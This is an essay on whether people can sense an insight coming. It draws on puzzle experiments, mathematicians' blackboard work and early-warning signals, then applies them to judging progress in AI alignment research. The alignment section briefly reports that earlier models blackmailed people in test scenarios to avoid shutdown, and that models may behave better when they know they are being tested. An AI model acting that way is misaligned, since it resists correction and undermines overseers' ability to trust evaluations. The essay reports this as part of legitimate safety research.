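Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, found something similar with picture-like word puzzles. One puzzle showed the Russian equivalent of "KNOW LEDGE", and the answer was a phrase meaning a gap in knowledge. The 160 participants saw the correct answer after each puzzle and marked their own. In 269 cases they marked a wrong answer as right. Their Aha ratings for these answers averaged 3.29 out of 7, compared with 2.44 for wrong answers they marked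 as wrong. A strong Aha may have made people reluctant to give up an answer. But some of the wrong answers they marked as right may have been near misses, which could produce a stronger Aha and be easier to mistake for the correct answer.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that the feeling of insight is often right but sometimes badly wrong because its strength partly reflects how well a new idea fits with what the solver already knows. If so, an expert with decades of sound experience can trust it more than a beginner can, and people with poor information will tend to have false insights. The "insight fallacy" is their term for concluding that an idea is true only because it came with this feeling.

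One of their examples is the mathematician Yitang Zhang, who had the key idea for a result about prime numbers while waiting to go to a concert in 2012. Zhang "immediately knew that it would work" and then spent several months verifying it. We can't learn from stories like this how often such certainty is justified, because people rarely record the flashes of inspiration that turned out to be wrong. The Aha feeling also comes with the idea, so even if it were perfectly reliable, Zhang could not have used it to predict the idea a week earlier.

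### What people can tell beforehand

Solvers have some sense of how hard a puzzle will be for them before they reach an answer. Moroshkina and colleagues asked people to rate each puzzle's difficulty from 1 to 7 after looking at it for five seconds. Excluding puzzles that people solved almost at once, the ratings averaged about 4.0 for puzzles they went on to solve, 4.9 for those they got wrong and 5.5 for those they never answered.

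The ratings also predicted how long a correct answer would take. Each extra point of expected difficulty went with about 2.5 more seconds of solving time when the Aha was weakest and about 1.9 more when it was strongest, so the link was about a quarter weaker with the strongest Aha.

This seems to conflict with the 1987 result that people could hardly predict which riddles they would solve. Practice is one likely reason. Moroshkina's participants worked through 55 puzzles of the same type and saw the correct answer after each one, so they could learn what an easy puzzle looked like, while Metcalfe and Wiebe's students faced a handful of unrelated riddles. The newer ratings also predict performance on tasks lasting less than half a minute. And a person can know that a puzzle looks hard without being able to tell, partway through, that the answer is close.

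Researchers still cite the original warmth result as sound. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* (2023), for example, uses it as evidence that solutions to insight problems arrive abruptly and as a whole. The overall evidence supports a narrower claim, that on short puzzles where the obvious approach is wrong, people usually have little sense that they are near the answer until the last few seconds before they find it.

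Someone who feels stuck on a word riddle may be close to solving it. When Kizilirmak and colleagues' participants failed to solve a riddle, their average warmth stayed between 0 and 1 for the whole 30 seconds. On the riddles they solved with an Aha, their warmth rose by an average of 2.59 after the third-to-last rating. The scale ends at 4, so that rating can't have averaged more than about 1.4. Participants therefore felt almost as cold ten or fifteen seconds before finding an answer as they did on riddles they never solved.

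## Progress that the solver does not feel

Someone who gives a low warmth rating ten seconds before solving a riddle may have made no progress by then, or their thinking may already have changed in a way that made the answer likely, without their noticing. Warmth ratings can't distinguish these cases, because they record only what the solver notices. Telling them apart requires a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the solver's opinion.

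### Six mathematicians at the blackboard

*An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a measure in what people do while they are stuck. The researchers filmed six PhD-level mathematicians working alone at blackboards and thinking aloud. The problems came from the Putnam competition, a six-hour contest for undergraduates where the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120.

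*Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same sessions, gives the problems. In one, the solver must prove that any 12 numbers between 1 and 12 include three that are the sides of an acute triangle. A triangle is acute if the squares of its two shorter sides add up to more than the square of the longest. If no three of the numbers work, then in increasing order, the square of each number from the third on is at least the sum of the two squares before it. The squares therefore grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), whose twelfth term is 144, so the largest number would have to be more than 12, which the problem rules out. The proof is short once the solver thinks to connect triangles with a growing list of squares.

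One researcher, who didn't know the hypothesis, noted each time a mathematician's attention moved to an equation, diagram or other inscription on the board. The count was 4,653 shifts over 14 sessions, including a pilot. A second researcher noted each time someone voiced an insight, for example by saying "aha". The main analysis left out the pilot and covered 12 sessions, which contained 24 insights in just over four hours.

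The researchers then calculated how predictable each shift was from the previous 60 seconds of activity. They measured this as surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of the shift given that activity. A shift that was certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits.

One mathematician had drawn a line to represent a range of numbers. From there she usually turned to a nearby list of numbers, a move with a probability of about .44, or about 1.2 bits of surprisal (−log₂ .44). About thirty seconds before an insight, she turned instead to a triangle on the far side of the board, a move with a probability of about .11, or about 3.2 bits.

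Surprisal averaged 1.23 bits shortly before an insight and 1.07 at other times. The difference is small, equivalent to the typical shift having a probability of 43% instead of 48%. On average, surprisal began to rise more than two minutes before the insight, peaked just after it and then fell sharply.

To check that the rise wasn't just a result of how busy the board was, the researchers shuffled the order of the inscriptions within each session 500 times. This kept the timing of the shifts and the number of visits to each inscription, but removed any pattern in where attention went next. Only about 3% of the shuffled records showed as large a rise before insights as the real data.

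The 2022 paper compared each shift with everything earlier in the session instead of just the last minute. The averages were higher, at 2.14 and 1.98 bits, but the gap was the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on that choice, though it still comes from the same six people. The 2022 paper also found that mathematicians wrote fewer new things just before an insight, when about 3.5% of their shifts went to a new inscription, compared with 7.4% away from insights.

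The researchers didn't ask the mathematicians how close they felt to a solution, so the study can't show that they felt nothing. The mathematicians may have changed their behaviour on purpose. Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings* notes that an idea already forming could have led them to connect different parts of the board, or frustration could have led them to look for new connections, which then produced the idea. Only in the first case would they have made progress before they started looking for new connections.

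The gradual climb is also an average over many insights. If surprisal had jumped suddenly before each one, two minutes ahead in some cases and ten seconds in others, the average would still look smooth.

### How a flat feeling can hide a real approach

Tabatabaeian and colleagues use a simple model, adapted from ecology, to show how an insight could be sudden and still give advance signs. Understanding, U, runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (complete understanding) and changes according to

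dU/dt = γ(1 − U)² / (0.1² + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U)

plus small random disturbances. The first term is the push towards a new idea, and γ sets its strength. The second is the pull of the old idea.

While γ is low, understanding behaves like a ball in a hollow. Disturbances move it, but it rolls back to the bottom, which represents confusion. As γ rises, the hollow gets shallower, and just above γ = 0.26 it disappears. The ball then rolls to a second hollow near U = 1, which represents the insight.

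The equation gives the position of the confused resting point and the time a small disturbance takes to fade:

| γ | Understanding at the confused resting point | Time for a disturbance to fade, relative to γ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 0.50 | 20 |

Ecologists call the pattern in the last column "critical slowing down". Disturbances last longer, so they accumulate and understanding swings more widely. In the model, understanding also determines where the simulated mathematician looks next, so wider swings make behaviour less predictable. In 24 simulated sessions, surprisal, which measures this unpredictability, averaged 0.86 bits just before an insight and 0.75 at other times.

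A solver can get closer to a solution without feeling any progress. A mathematician who judges progress by whether the latest attempt works will report none, because every attempt still fails. Meanwhile, the mathematician may be growing less committed to the old idea, so that a small nudge that would have done nothing an hour ago is now enough to make them drop it.

The table also shows that understanding in this model rises from 0.11 to 0.50 before the jump, so a solver who could sense it directly would feel warmer. The model has no variable for what the solver feels, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues say it isn't meant to be psychologically realistic. It shows that a hidden approach to a solution is possible, but not whether real insights happen this way. It also can't be used to study false alarms, because γ always rises past the critical value and every simulated session ends in an insight.

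### Guesses that improve before the answer

Kenneth Bowers and colleagues looked for unfelt progress in their 1990 paper *Intuition in the Context of Discovery*. In one task, they showed people two three-word riddles like the one whose answer was "horse", but only one had an answer. People who couldn't find it still picked the solvable riddle more often than chance. A Macmillan textbook figure, *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, presents a similar result as evidence that insight is gradual. But participants only had to judge which riddle had a solution, and someone can be right about that without being any closer to finding it.

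Another of Bowers's tasks comes closer to measuring progress toward a solution. People saw up to 15 clue words, one at a time, and guessed the answer after each. They typically needed about ten clues to find it, but their wrong guesses were getting closer to it in meaning before then. Bowers and colleagues concluded that a sense of the pattern builds up outside awareness until it is strong enough to become a conscious hunch.

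This is hard to apply to someone who is stuck, because the experimenter kept supplying information. Löffler and Topolinski (2023), in *The Accumulated Clues Task (ACT)*, add that Bowers had put the strongest clues in the last three places. The theory is also vague about how the clues guide the search. *Search and Coherence-Building in Intuition and Insight Problem Solving* argues that each new clue brings to mind many irrelevant words as well as the right one, so ten clues could confuse the solver as easily as help.

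Löffler and Topolinski made a German version in which the clues come steadily closer to the answer, and gave it to 100 people. If solvers approached the answer at the same steady rate, their chance of solving a list should have kept growing with each clue. Instead, solutions to most lists bunched at one or two points in the sequence of clues. In the list for "factory", many people got the answer from the opening clues, which included "chimney", "brick" and "corporation". Those who solved it needed five clues on average, but 42% of people never solved it, even after all 15. People who didn't get the answer from the early clues were much less likely to get it later, although the later clues were more closely related to it.

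Eye movements can also give advance signs of an insight. Tayag's *Scientists Can Predict Your "Eureka" Moment Before You Have It* describes an experiment in which Ian Krajbich and James Wei Chen had 59 students play 30 rounds of a game, choosing a number from 0 to 11. Zero was always the best choice, but few students saw this immediately. Some kept looking back at the same number, and how often they did this in the first few rounds predicted how soon they would have their epiphany.

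Of the players, 42% settled on the right answer, zero, and 37% on a wrong number. So an observer who could tell only that a player was about to decide would have had little reason to expect the right answer. The blackboard study has a similar limitation because it counted insights by what the mathematicians said, and people also say "aha" to ideas that turn out to be wrong.

### From a sign to a forecast

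Someone watching the mathematicians might have had trouble predicting their insights. The six mathematicians had 24 insights in 245 minutes, so the chance of one in any given minute was about 10%. Suppose an alarm based on surprisal went off in 60% of the minutes just before an insight and in 40% of all other minutes. These rates are invented, but a small difference in average surprisal could easily produce similar ones. After an alarm, the chance of an insight in the next minute would be about 14%, so about six out of seven alarms would be false.

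The true rates could be better or worse than this. Tabatabaeian and colleagues report average surprisal before insights and at other times, but a forecaster can't work out from these averages how often a burst of unusual behaviour was not followed by an insight. Only one of the 14 sessions had no insight, so they could learn little from sessions without one.

Looking back only at cases that ended in collapse can also create a warning sign where nothing was building up. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population whose living conditions never changed. In 266 runs, the population died out by chance. Before the collapse, many of those runs showed the standard signs of critical slowing down, which are rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each measurement becoming more like the one before). The signs appeared because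 a population can't die out without first drifting a long way from its usual size. Selecting only the collapses leaves out any populations that started to drift but recovered.

The same thing could happen at a blackboard. Suppose a mathematician has made no hidden progress and tries unusual connections now and then until one works. An unusual connection will then tend to come shortly before the insight. The shuffling test rules out a chance pattern in the order of shifts, but it can't rule out this explanation, because here the connection really does lead to the insight. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the mathematician was any closer before trying that connection.

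Looking back from financial crashes can make a warning signal seem more reliable than it is. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before every known crash the researchers examined, but also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

Ordinary growth or decline can also produce false warning signs. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) tested simple curves, such as exponential growth, with random noise added. None of these curves could tip from one state to another, but 11 of the combinations of curve and noise showed both standard warning signs. Subtracting the underlying trend removed all the false signals.

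A system can also change abruptly without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats only adult prey. As the predators approached collapse, the only warning sign was in the number of young prey. That sign disappeared if the random disturbances affected adults instead of the young, because the system was recovering more slowly in only one direction and those disturbances didn't push it that way. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, conclude more generally that the absence of a signal doesn't rule out an approaching transition. For a mathematician, this would mean that predictable behaviour is weak evidence that no insight is coming.

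Early warning signals have mostly performed poorly on real systems. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) summarises a large ecological test by Burthe and colleagues in which 9% of 170 results for variance were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were missed changes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found that most indicators did no better than chance on records from nine lakes.

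The evidence on people is little better. In *Anticipating transitions in mental health in at-risk youth* (Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues, 2021), 122 young people filled in daily questionnaires for six months. Warning signals appeared in 59% of those whose mental health suddenly dropped, but also in 47% of those without such a drop. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) finds little support for using these signals in clinical psychology and calls for predictions made in real time.

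In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) separate three questions: whether a system can tip, whether anyone can detect the warning signs in realistic data, and whether those signs help predict what will happen. Their models of honeybee colonies can tip, but simulated records one year long gave no lasting, statistically reliable signal. In much longer records with frequent enough sampling, a signal took about 1,600 days to emerge.

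For the third question, they used real temperature records from five hives that collapsed and five that survived. A useful indicator should rise more in hives that later collapse. With readings every 20 minutes, rising variance identified the collapsing hive in a pair 53% of the time and rising autocorrelation 38%, compared with 50% for guessing. A fall in average temperature did better, at 66%. Ten hives are too few to trust the exact figures.

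By these standards, the blackboard study offers a model in which insight can arrive through a tipping point, and evidence of a change that is detectable, on average, before real insights. It hasn't yet tested whether this change can be used to predict an insight. A proper test would fix an alarm threshold in advance, apply it to new mathematicians while they work, and count the false alarms.

### Looking for hidden progress in a whole field

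Researchers have found clearer evidence of hidden progress inside a neural network, whose internal workings they can record completely. In "grokking", a network does well on its training examples early on but badly on new ones, until its performance on new ones suddenly improves much later in training. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a case of this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113.

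The researchers examined the trained network and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle, using a handful of frequencies, and added them by combining the rotations. They then checked saved copies from earlier in training to measure how much each one relied on those frequencies. This reliance grew gradually while the network still performed poorly on new examples. Its performance improved suddenly later, as it lost the memorised answers that had been interfering.

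Anyone watching only the test scores would have thought nothing was happening. But Nanda and colleagues could build their measure only because they had a finished network to take apart. They had to know which frequencies it used before they could look for them in the earlier copies. Someone working on an unsolved problem has no finished solution to work back from.

Surprisal can be calculated without knowing the answer, so it doesn't have this drawback. Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest combining records of moment-to-moment work with publication data to study creativity over longer periods. A comparable measure for a research field might be how often papers connect topics that earlier papers had not connected. If the blackboard result also held for research fields, such connections would become more common before a breakthrough.

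None of these studies tests such a measure on a field, so they provide no evidence that it would work. It would also face the problems that ecologists have met. A growing field may produce more unusual combinations just because people with different backgrounds are joining it, much as a growth curve can set off a false alarm. The important change could happen in unpublished work, so that papers stay predictable until the breakthrough. A hive sensor can take a reading every 20 minutes, but a field may have only a few breakthroughs in a decade from which to learn what normally comes before one.

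Testing the measure would therefore require records from many fields, including ones where the expected breakthrough never came. Researchers would have to decide what counts as a breakthrough before seeing the measure's values, and then check whether it predicted breakthroughs better than the base rate in similar fields.

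## Whether the puzzle results apply to alignment research

The argument for applying the puzzle results to alignment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't sense that an insight is coming.
2. Alignment, or a particular research agenda, still needs an insight.
3. What is true of puzzles that take minutes is also true of research that takes years.
4. So alignment researchers can't sense how close they are to a solution.

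The experiments show only that people usually have little sense of an insight until a few seconds before it arrives. This is weaker than the opening premise, so the conclusion must be weaker too. The conclusion also covers only what researchers can feel, and they may be able to estimate how close they are in other ways, such as from records of similar problems. The word "still" matters too, because a team that has already had its key idea may have only routine work left.

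### Is an insight still missing?

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks researchers are confused about basic concepts. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he plans to look inside an AI system for its own concepts, find a good target among them, and make the system aim at it. This means translating between the system's concepts and human ones. He argues that nobody can do that reliably without understanding "natural abstraction", roughly the question of which concepts many different minds would form from the same environment.

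Interpretability researchers often treat a single neuron, or a single direction in a network's activity, as representing one concept, then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers choose units that are easy to measure instead of discovering which ones the network uses.

One of his examples shows how a missing concept can produce a false sense of progress. Engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they redesign it until the leak has zero correlation with the signals. An adversary may still learn something. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, but anyone who picks up a leak of 0 knows that the signal was 0. The engineers should have been reducing mutual information, which measures everything one signal reveals about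 another and is about 0.92 bits here, out of a possible 1.58. Without that concept, they could see the correlation fall towards zero and think they were nearly done while the device was still leaking.

*AFFINE a retrospective*, by the organisers of a seminar on the fundamentals of alignment, similarly says that current concepts of mind, cognition and values are lacking.

The work at Anthropic that Jan Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved* sounds more like algebra. Anthropic measures how aligned a model is by having one AI system try to draw bad behaviour out of it and another judge the result. By this measure, the model released in September 2025 was much better than those from May, and November's was better still. Earlier models had blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. After the team added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, the behaviour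 almost disappeared from the tests.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak also writes that alignment will take repeated rounds of experiments, not just one clever idea. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he compares it to computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of defence, and to aviation, where deaths per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold in 50 years, or roughly 9% a year. With a record like that, a regulator can estimate when the rate will reach a target without predicting any particular invention. But Barak points out that AI developers don't have 50 years, or a single outcome to track, such as whether a plane landed safely.

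The field also generally lacks measurements it can trust and standards it can hold a system to, although it is trying to become more like engineering. FAR.AI, which held a workshop for nearly 200 people in July 2026, reports this in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Leike says his team worked on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, for much of 2025 but made little progress. The team has a guess about why but doesn't really know. On these tasks, the team is more like the gardener with the fourth tree.

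In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger worries more about missing evidence than about missing concepts. In early 2024 he listed three ways a model's aims might go badly wrong. He was most worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these reward gathering resources and power. He gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. By late 2025 developers had done little training of this kind, so he thought their good record was little evidence about this risk. He has cut his estimate of the chance that models become dangerously misaligned just from learning to predict text from 5–10% to 1–5%, because much larger models have shown no sign of it.

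A reader replied to Hubinger that each aligned model can help align the next, slightly smarter one, as in a proof by induction. If so, the remaining work repeats the same step, and past successes are good evidence that later steps will work. Hubinger answered that capabilities are growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. In that case, each step is harder than the last, and one may need a new idea.

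Researchers therefore can't settle from the record so far whether "alignment" needs an insight. The question is easier to answer for a single agenda. Wentworth says his agenda needs one, while Leike's has progressed without one on problems that people can check.

### From steam engines to P versus NP

Hubinger places his own view on a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its levels, from easiest to hardest, are trivial, building the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

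Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than developing the steam engine if developers only have to train away faults that they can easily detect. He argues that the evidence doesn't rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo program. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

Apollo and P versus NP differ in more than the amount of work they require. Apollo employed hundreds of thousands of people, far more than have ever worked on P versus NP, but hiring that many mathematicians might not produce a proof. Somewhere between these two levels of difficulty, the main obstacle changes from the number of tasks to the lack of an idea. Apollo's managers could list the parts that had not yet flown, but nobody can list the steps that remain in a proof of P versus NP. If alignment is impossible, further work cannot bring researchers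 closer to a solution.

Calling alignment "Apollo-sized" therefore implies that its remaining work will break down into recognisable tasks. Researchers who aren't sure where alignment falls on the scale can't be sure that the work will break down this way.

### Naming the insight

Supporters of an agenda that needs an insight should be able to say whether they have had it. *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo 2022, also posted as *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*) suggests a way to check. Someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain its key idea so that listeners quickly see it would be a big insight if true, even if they don't agree that it solves the problem. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration easily passes this test.

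Ngo also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. One sign is that the author can't immediately explain why the proof fails for 2SAT, a logic problem that computers can solve quickly but that closely resembles the problems the proof is meant to show are hard. If the same argument would also show that 2SAT is hard, it must contain a mistake.

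Ngo then discusses the ideas behind several alignment proposals. One is that people can supervise a complex task better if they break it into parts. He replies that people already do this whenever they evaluate anything, so the hard part is deciding how to divide the task. Another is that an AI system will accept correction if it is uncertain about what people want. Ngo doesn't believe this. He thinks none of the ideas is powerful enough to solve a hard version of alignment.

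He would like anyone proposing a method to say which part of it overcomes the difficulty of alignment, or to admit that the method is meant for a world where alignment is fairly easy. He spent some time looking for this part in a proposal by Paul Christiano for extracting a model's knowledge, but couldn't see how it would match the model's concepts to human ones. When he asked, Christiano's main answer was that this might be easy.

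In the comments, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked for an explanation or a source for another idea on Ngo's list, that "weight-sharing" (using the same parameters in several parts of a model) makes deception much harder. Johannes Treutlein suggested that it might make deception easier. Their comments show that other people can quickly test an idea once someone has named it, but they don't show that every good approach has an idea that can be named.

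Adam Shimi thought the rule too strict. He argued that great ideas often look unconvincing at first and grow out of mistaken ones, so a researcher who applied the rule early would drop useful mistakes. Ngo largely accepted this and said he would be happy if people just distinguished "I have an idea that may be big enough" from "this is the best direction I've got". Vaintrob similarly argues in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* that work can be worth doing before anyone has a complete story of how it will succeed.

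People in that position have good reason to continue, but they can't say they are close. Even if they can name the insight, they may still be far from a solution. Ngo points out that Darwin's insight took decades to develop into a mature theory.

Eric Drexler rejected the question. He argued that alignment is engineering, where people usually succeed by improving and combining many parts, and that spaceflight needed no special insight. But Apollo's engineers already had Newton's laws, which fits Wentworth's claim in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that engineering tends to work well where people already have a solid theory.

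Steam engines support Drexler's argument better, because they pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics. But their builders could see when a boiler had burst, and according to Hubinger, people overseeing a very capable AI system may not have such an obvious sign of failure.

### From minutes to years

People in the warmth experiments had at most a few minutes per problem, and the mathematicians' blackboard sessions averaged about twenty minutes. Research takes much longer and differs in other ways, some of which should make it easier to sense how close a solution is and some of which should make it harder.

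Psychologists pick insight riddles because the obvious approach fails, but nobody picked alignment for that reason. A researcher's first approach may therefore be partly right and produce real signs of progress. But people have usually already tried the obvious approaches to problems that have been open for a long time, which makes those problems more like riddles. Ngo also thinks alignment is unusually misleading because, by default, training that pushes a system towards general intelligence also pushes it towards misalignment. If he is right, a loose search for exceptions is more likely to find a proposal whose flaw nobody can spot than one that works.

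People in the experiments knew that the riddles had answers and could often check theirs in seconds, whereas alignment researchers don't know whether the solution they want exists and may not recognise it if they find it. False confidence is therefore more dangerous for the researchers. In the 1986 experiments, a high warmth rating was a sign of error, and a researcher with no quick way to check could stay confident in a wrong answer for years.

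Research does produce intermediate results, which should help researchers judge how close they are. In a comment on *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (Raemon, 2024), aysja suggests that it produces them even when an insight is missing. While people are stuck, they gather constraints that the answer must satisfy, and the insight comes when they think of something that satisfies them all. Darwin's voyage on the Beagle had persuaded him that species change gradually, but he didn't know what caused the changes. Neither an animal's will nor the direct effect of its surroundings seemed to explain them. The answer came to him later, in his carriage. Before then, he could have listed the explanations he had ruled out, but he couldn't have said how many more he would have to rule out.

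Colleagues can catch mistakes, as Nick Katz did with Wiles's proof. They may also give a better idea of a problem's difficulty. Other people's results predicted the 1987 students' success on riddles much better than the students' own forecasts did. But those people attempted the riddles separately. Colleagues with the same training may share a false assumption, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence. A comment on *Alignment is not solved* raises the same problem for research done by copies of one AI model, which would tend to make the same errors.

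Researchers also take long breaks, after which they can return to an old approach and notice that it looks different. How much this helps depends on how long the warning before an insight lasts. In the 1987 experiments, any warning came mostly in the last 15 seconds, which is too late to help plan research. If the warning grows in proportion to the length of the work, 15 seconds of a four-minute puzzle would correspond to six months of the eight years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles did return to an old approach, but he doesn't seem to have had such a warning.

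Finally, people solving a riddle are given the question, while researchers have to find it and can spend years on the wrong one. Shimi gives the example of Galileo, who on one account redefined rest and movement to make them consistent with a moving Earth. Astronomers using the old definitions could reasonably have thought he was changing the rules. Until someone finds the right question, researchers may be judging how close they are to the wrong goal.

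Because of these differences, alignment researchers can see the work already done more clearly than puzzle solvers can. But the differences give little reason to think researchers can sense when they are getting closer to a missing idea. Nobody in these experiments rated their warmth over months or years, so whether the results extend to alignment research is untested.

### An agenda that mixes both kinds of work

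Wentworth's agenda has already produced one insight and needs another. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he describes "natural latents" as a major foothold on understanding natural abstraction. A bent coin's bias, meaning how often it lands heads, is an example. If the coin is flipped a thousand times, then another thousand, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch by looking at the other.

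The bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the batches and Λ is the bias, then

- Λ can be estimated closely from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone (redundancy), and
- P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so the batches are independent once Λ is known (mediation).

The energy of a gas is one of Wentworth's examples. Collisions quickly make individual molecules unpredictable, but an observer can still estimate the energy from many small regions of the gas. Any observer, human or AI, would therefore have reason to use energy as a concept.

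This idea led to more incremental work, and natural latents were Wentworth's main focus in 2023 and 2024. His team found, for example, that the conditions can help divide a description of an electronic circuit into wires and transistors. Someone extending a result like this to a new kind of system can often see which parts of the proof are missing. Their sense of being close to finishing deserves some trust, because the proof will either work or fail.

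That trust shouldn't extend to the rest of the agenda. At the end of 2025 Wentworth wrote that the team needed to find the next foothold and didn't know what it would look like. He could name some of the open questions, such as how a law about gases relates its variables. Natural latents might show which variables belong in the law, but they give little information about how it relates them. The team can name this question without knowing how many steps the answer will take, and the time they spent on the previous foothold is little help in estimating the time needed for the next.

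Progress within the agenda may also bring researchers no closer to solving alignment. A reader who had followed the early work told Wentworth that natural latents didn't look like much progress. One complaint was that the theory seemed to lump together particular objects, such as one tree, with general concepts, such as trees. If the reader is right, researchers could feel closer to a solution with each theorem without getting closer, like the solver who finishes the wrong calculation about the horse.

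Work on Leike's agenda is incremental now but may need an insight later. Leike expects that once people can no longer understand what models are doing, the work will feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. The improvements in 2025 are good evidence about the next model that people can still check, but weaker evidence about models that people can't check.

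### Listing the remaining steps

Researchers who feel close to a solution can ask themselves whether they can list the remaining steps and whether they would recognise when each one was finished. Each step has to be something they know how to start. Without that requirement, Wiles could have listed "prove the missing result" as his only remaining step in 1986.

The answers differ even within one agenda:

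| Work | Can researchers list the steps? | Would they recognise each as finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model from blackmailing people in tests | Yes | Mostly, but the model may behave better because it knows it is being tested |
| Extending natural latents to a similar system | Largely | Yes, if they can prove the result |
| Finding the next foothold in natural abstraction | No | Perhaps |
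| Supervising fuzzy tasks | Partly | Often not |

Researchers can sometimes check whether they would recognise success. Aaronson's 2SAT test catches a faulty proof by applying the proof to a case where the answer is known. Alignment researchers can similarly test their methods on model organisms, which are models with a known fault. If a method rates one of these models as safe, they shouldn't trust it on other models.

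The list should also include combining the results into a judgment about the whole system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about handing alignment research to AI systems, warns that even correct findings could lead to an overconfident safety assessment if researchers combine them wrongly. Getting people to use the method is another step. Cryptographers knew by 1996 that MD5, a common way to check that data hadn't changed, had weaknesses, but Barak notes that many systems still used it in 2020.

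A list of remaining steps can look complete and still be wrong. When Wiles announced his proof, the only step he could have listed was having it checked, but he had more than a year of repairs ahead. A sceptical colleague can help by writing a list without seeing the researcher's. If the colleague's list includes a step that nobody knows how to start, the researcher may be close to reaching that step but has no basis for saying how close the solution is.

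## What research taste can and cannot judge

Researchers have to choose what to work on long before they can list the remaining steps. They rely on research taste, which is skill at judging which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. Taste covers several different judgments, and the insight experiments tested only some of them. So even if people can't sense an insight coming, it doesn't follow that they should distrust their taste in general.

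### Four judgments under one name

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda uses the word more broadly, for the intuitions that guide any research decision without an obvious answer, such as which odd result to follow up. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to work on it).

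None of these definitions singles out the judgment of how close a result is. Suppose a researcher wants to build a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify when the model represents its input as a test. She has to judge whether the detector would matter for safety and whether the idea is sound, since it might only pick up the formal wording of test questions. She also has to guess how her next experiment will turn out and how close she is to a detector that works on the models it was meant for.

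Someone can be good at one of these judgments and bad at another. Wiles was right about his approach to Fermat's Last Theorem but overestimated how far off a proof might be.

The warmth experiments are about nearness to a solution, and the predictions students made before starting are about the related question of whether they would succeed at all. Nobody asked the students to judge whether a riddle was worth solving or to find the flaw in someone else's answer. The research on false insights does bear on soundness, because a wrong idea that comes with an Aha can feel right. But a researcher can test an idea after having it, while she can only test a feeling of nearness by waiting for the result.

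A researcher who cannot tell how close a solution is may still be very good at picking questions and spotting flaws. A good record of predicting experimental results is also weak evidence that someone can predict when a research agenda will mature.

### When intuition can be trained

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in expert intuition, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgments were often right. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

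Chess players meet both conditions. People who forecast politics many years ahead meet neither, because the cues are unreliable and the outcomes arrive too late to learn much from. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a professional can be skilled at only some parts of a job.

Research taste may well be this kind of uneven skill. In ten years, a researcher who finishes one experiment a week sees about 500 results, but only two agenda outcomes if each agenda takes five years to succeed or fail.

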